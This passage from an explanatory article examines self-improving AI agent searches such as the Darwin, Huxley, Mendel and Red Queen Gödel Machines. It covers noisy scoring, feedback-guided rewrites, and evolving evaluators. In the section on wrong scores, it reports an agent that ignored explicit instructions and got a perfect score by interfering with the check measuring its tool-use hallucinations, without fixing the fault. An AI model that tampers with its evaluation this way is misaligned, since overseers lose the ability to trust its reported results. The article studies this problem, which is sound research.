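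The edits may still have been useful and the diagnoses correct. The system asks for general improvements, and an edit that helps with every failure equally would look undirected by this measure. The agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failure, so some information may get lost. The records also come from only six runs of a single system.

On SWE-bench, a typical edit led the agent to solve about seven tasks it had failed and fail about six it had solved, out of 58. The average gain was 1.1 points. Scores could still rise a lot because the edits varied so much in their effects. Suppose each working edit is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's true score by six points. A search that returns to the parent after every loss needs an average of two working edits per gain. Rising from 20% to 50% takes five gains, or about ten working edits. The real search produced about 40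 working edits. A search that always builds on the latest agent also keeps the losses, which tend to cancel the gains.

He simulated the full search with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The median simulated run reached a best score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. In a version where the original agent edited all its descendants, the median simulated run reached 44%, compared with 39% in the real run. Undirected edits and selection are therefore enough to explain the rise, but they may not be the actual explanation, because the simulation took its settings from the same runs it was meant to reproduce.

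Self-editing produced working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. The original agent became less reliable at editing its descendants as their code grew less like its own. But better agents did not make edits that raised scores more. Self-improvement in these runs seems to have given selection more working candidates without making each one better.

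### Selecting on a noisy score

An agent's score depends partly on luck, because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A search that keeps the highest-scoring agents will therefore tend to keep lucky ones as well as good ones.

He's figures show how large this effect is. In the main SWE-bench search, the changes in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. In the search without an archive, where the edits seemed to have almost no effect, it was 3.3 points. If all of that 3.3 is noise, and the main search was equally noisy, the true gains in the main search had a standard deviation of √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points. The expected true gain is then:

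expected true gain = measured gain × 6.4² / (6.4² + 3.3²)

The fraction is 0.79, so an edit with a measured gain of 10 points has a true gain of about 7.9 points on average. The formula assumes that true gains average zero, and that true gains and noise both follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other.

That applies to a comparison over about 58 tasks. On a ten-task test, the score of an agent with an even chance of solving each task has a standard deviation of about 16 points. If 16 replaces 3.3 in the formula, the fraction falls to 0.14, and a measured gain of 10 points suggests a true gain of only about 1.4. This treats the ten tasks as a fresh sample and the parent's success rate as known. If parent and child take the same ten tasks, some of the noise cancels. It might then be nearer 8 points, which would raise the estimated true gain to about 3.9.

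The more agents a program picks from, the more likely it is that the top score reflects luck. If 80 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and take a ten-task test, there is a 58% chance that at least one will solve nine or more tasks. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine gives its apparent winners longer tests.

A search can also rank agents by a more cautious score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the success rate that an agent has a 95% probability of exceeding under a simple statistical model. An agent that solves nine of ten tasks scores about 64%, and one that solves 54 of 60 scores about 82%, although both solved 90%. This makes it harder for a lucky agent to win after a short test, but it also passes over some good agents that have taken few tests.

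### When feedback helps

He also ran controlled experiments in which feedback did guide the edits. In the first, the small language model Qwen3-4B answered 180 questions by following a few lines of written instructions. He then showed it one question it had got wrong, with the correct answer, and had it rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, it answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had got wrong.

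The overall score nevertheless fell by 19 points. On average, a rewrite repaired about ten failures and broke about 44 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers failed on form. The model had often rewritten the instruction to reason briefly and answer in a set format, so its answers ran too long or ended in the wrong way. Repairing the failure shown is therefore a poor measure of whether a rewrite improves the agent.

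The result changed when the instructions contained deliberate mistakes, such as a rule to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. One bad rule caused many failures, so removing it fixed many wrong answers at once. Rewrites fixed about 21 failures and broke about 11 correct answers, and the score rose by 5.4 points.

Even when the model could read both its own answer and the correct one, it sometimes misidentified the cause of its errors, which is a failure of credit assignment. Another planted rule required counts to be written as words, but the marking accepted "5" and not "five". In half of the 12 cases, the model wrongly concluded that it had broken the rule. None of its 12 rewrites solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

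A second study kept the target question fixed and varied which failure the model saw. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often after seeing its failure on that question than after seeing a similar failure. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. The revised instructions did better on new questions only when the original instructions contained a planted mistake. In a third setting, an agent that wrote short programs to query a shop's database improved even without planted mistakes, because it kept making the same errors with dates and prices. In these experiments, feedback helped when many failures shared a cause that the editor could fix.

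The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such causes by comparing failures. It chooses parents the same way as the Huxley machine but gives the editor more evidence. In some edits, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks. In others, it compares its failure with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line of descent.

Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks one of the five at random finds the fault one time in five. If a second task fails for the same reason and depends on only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of the two, and the editor finds it half the time. However, the editor can't know in advance that the two failures have the same cause. A successful attempt by another agent can also narrow the search.

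Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel and Huxley machines the same budget of 200 tests and 24 edits.

| Tasks | Original agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (60-task subset) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The gap on SWE-bench is only three tasks. The Polyglot gap is more impressive, and the agent that the Mendel machine found there also did better on harder problems from a different set. It solved 26.7% of them, compared with 13.3% for the Huxley machine's agent and 16.7% for the original. But searches vary from run to run, and the team could run only a few repeats. When they removed the comparison between lines of descent, the Mendel machine reached 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. That shortfall is probably noise, which suggests that differences of a few points between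 single searches mean little.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a related design, Group-Evolving Agents, which combines different branches of the search by having a group of agents take part in one editing step. Like sexual reproduction, both this design and the Mendel machine let one line use what another has found. In the Mendel machine, however, the agent reads a record of what the other agent did and writes its own version instead of copying the other agent's code.

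### When the score itself is wrong

A longer test is less noisy, but it can still reward the wrong thing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an attempt to use the program of that name to reduce a fault in its own agents, which sometimes reported using a tool that they had not used. An automatic check scored the agents on this fault. Many proposed real solutions, but one ignored explicit instructions and got a perfect score by interfering with what the check relied on, without fixing the fault.

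The agent could do this because it could edit part of the evaluator. Cocaine acts on an animal's dopamine signal in a similar way. The developers found the problem by reading the archive's record of changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could include a part that agents can't modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

An evaluator can also mislead a search that does not tamper with it. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of AI models that reproduce according to their test scores. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one value for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does. When the two values are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs look good but do harm. After selection on the test, this share rose to about 35%. It fell to zero when the test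 measured true value perfectly. In a more complex version, harmful beliefs that looked good became significantly rarer only when the evaluator improved and the questions changed over time. The simulation is very simple, but it illustrates why a fixed, imperfect test may not be enough to remove harmful beliefs.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator evolve. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do too. Iacob and colleagues chose this design because no benchmark can score a new scientific paper directly, but past decisions to accept or reject papers can show how good a reviewer is. Their system therefore evolves AI writers and AI reviewers together, and the reviewers score the writers.

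The search runs in stages. During each stage, one unchanging reviewer judges every writer, while challengers judge a fixed set of papers whose accept-or-reject decisions are already known. At the end of the stage, a challenger replaces the reviewer only if its cautious score on this set is higher. Without the fixed set, a reviewer could win by approving whatever the writers produced.

Testing reviewers against a set of known decisions doesn't rule out mistakes. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within two points of the truth, a new reviewer that scores at least as well as the old one could still be up to four points worse, because the old score may be two points too low and the new one two points too high. A larger set of known decisions makes this less likely.

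When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted eight of a writer's ten papers, and then a strict one accepted three of ten. The combined rate of 55% would not match either reviewer's standard, and a writer judged only by the lenient reviewer would look better than it is. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new reviewer took over.

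The Red Queen system was compared with one that combined the Huxley machine's search with the editable procedure from *Hyperagents* and kept its evaluators fixed. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those from the other system's writer. Without the one reviewer that came from the Red Queen system, the averages are about 44% and 26%, so any bias in that reviewer doesn't explain the difference. The advantage was less clear in writing mathematical proofs. Without the Red Queen system's own grader, its best prover only matched a hand-designed program.

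An evolving evaluator also helped where a reliable test already existed. On DeepSWE, a newer set of long programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting solved 68.8% of the held-out problems. The system with fixed evaluators raised this to 75.0%. The Red Queen system, which added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests, reached 82.1%. Because the search never used these problems, the scores on them are better evidence of improvement than the reviewers' opinions of papers.

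The AI reviewers' main weakness was leniency towards AI-written papers. One fixed reviewer accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written papers. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the known decisions. But equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two kinds of paper are equally good. No human reviewer read the AI-written papers, so the AI writers may have become better at science or only at satisfying AI reviewers.
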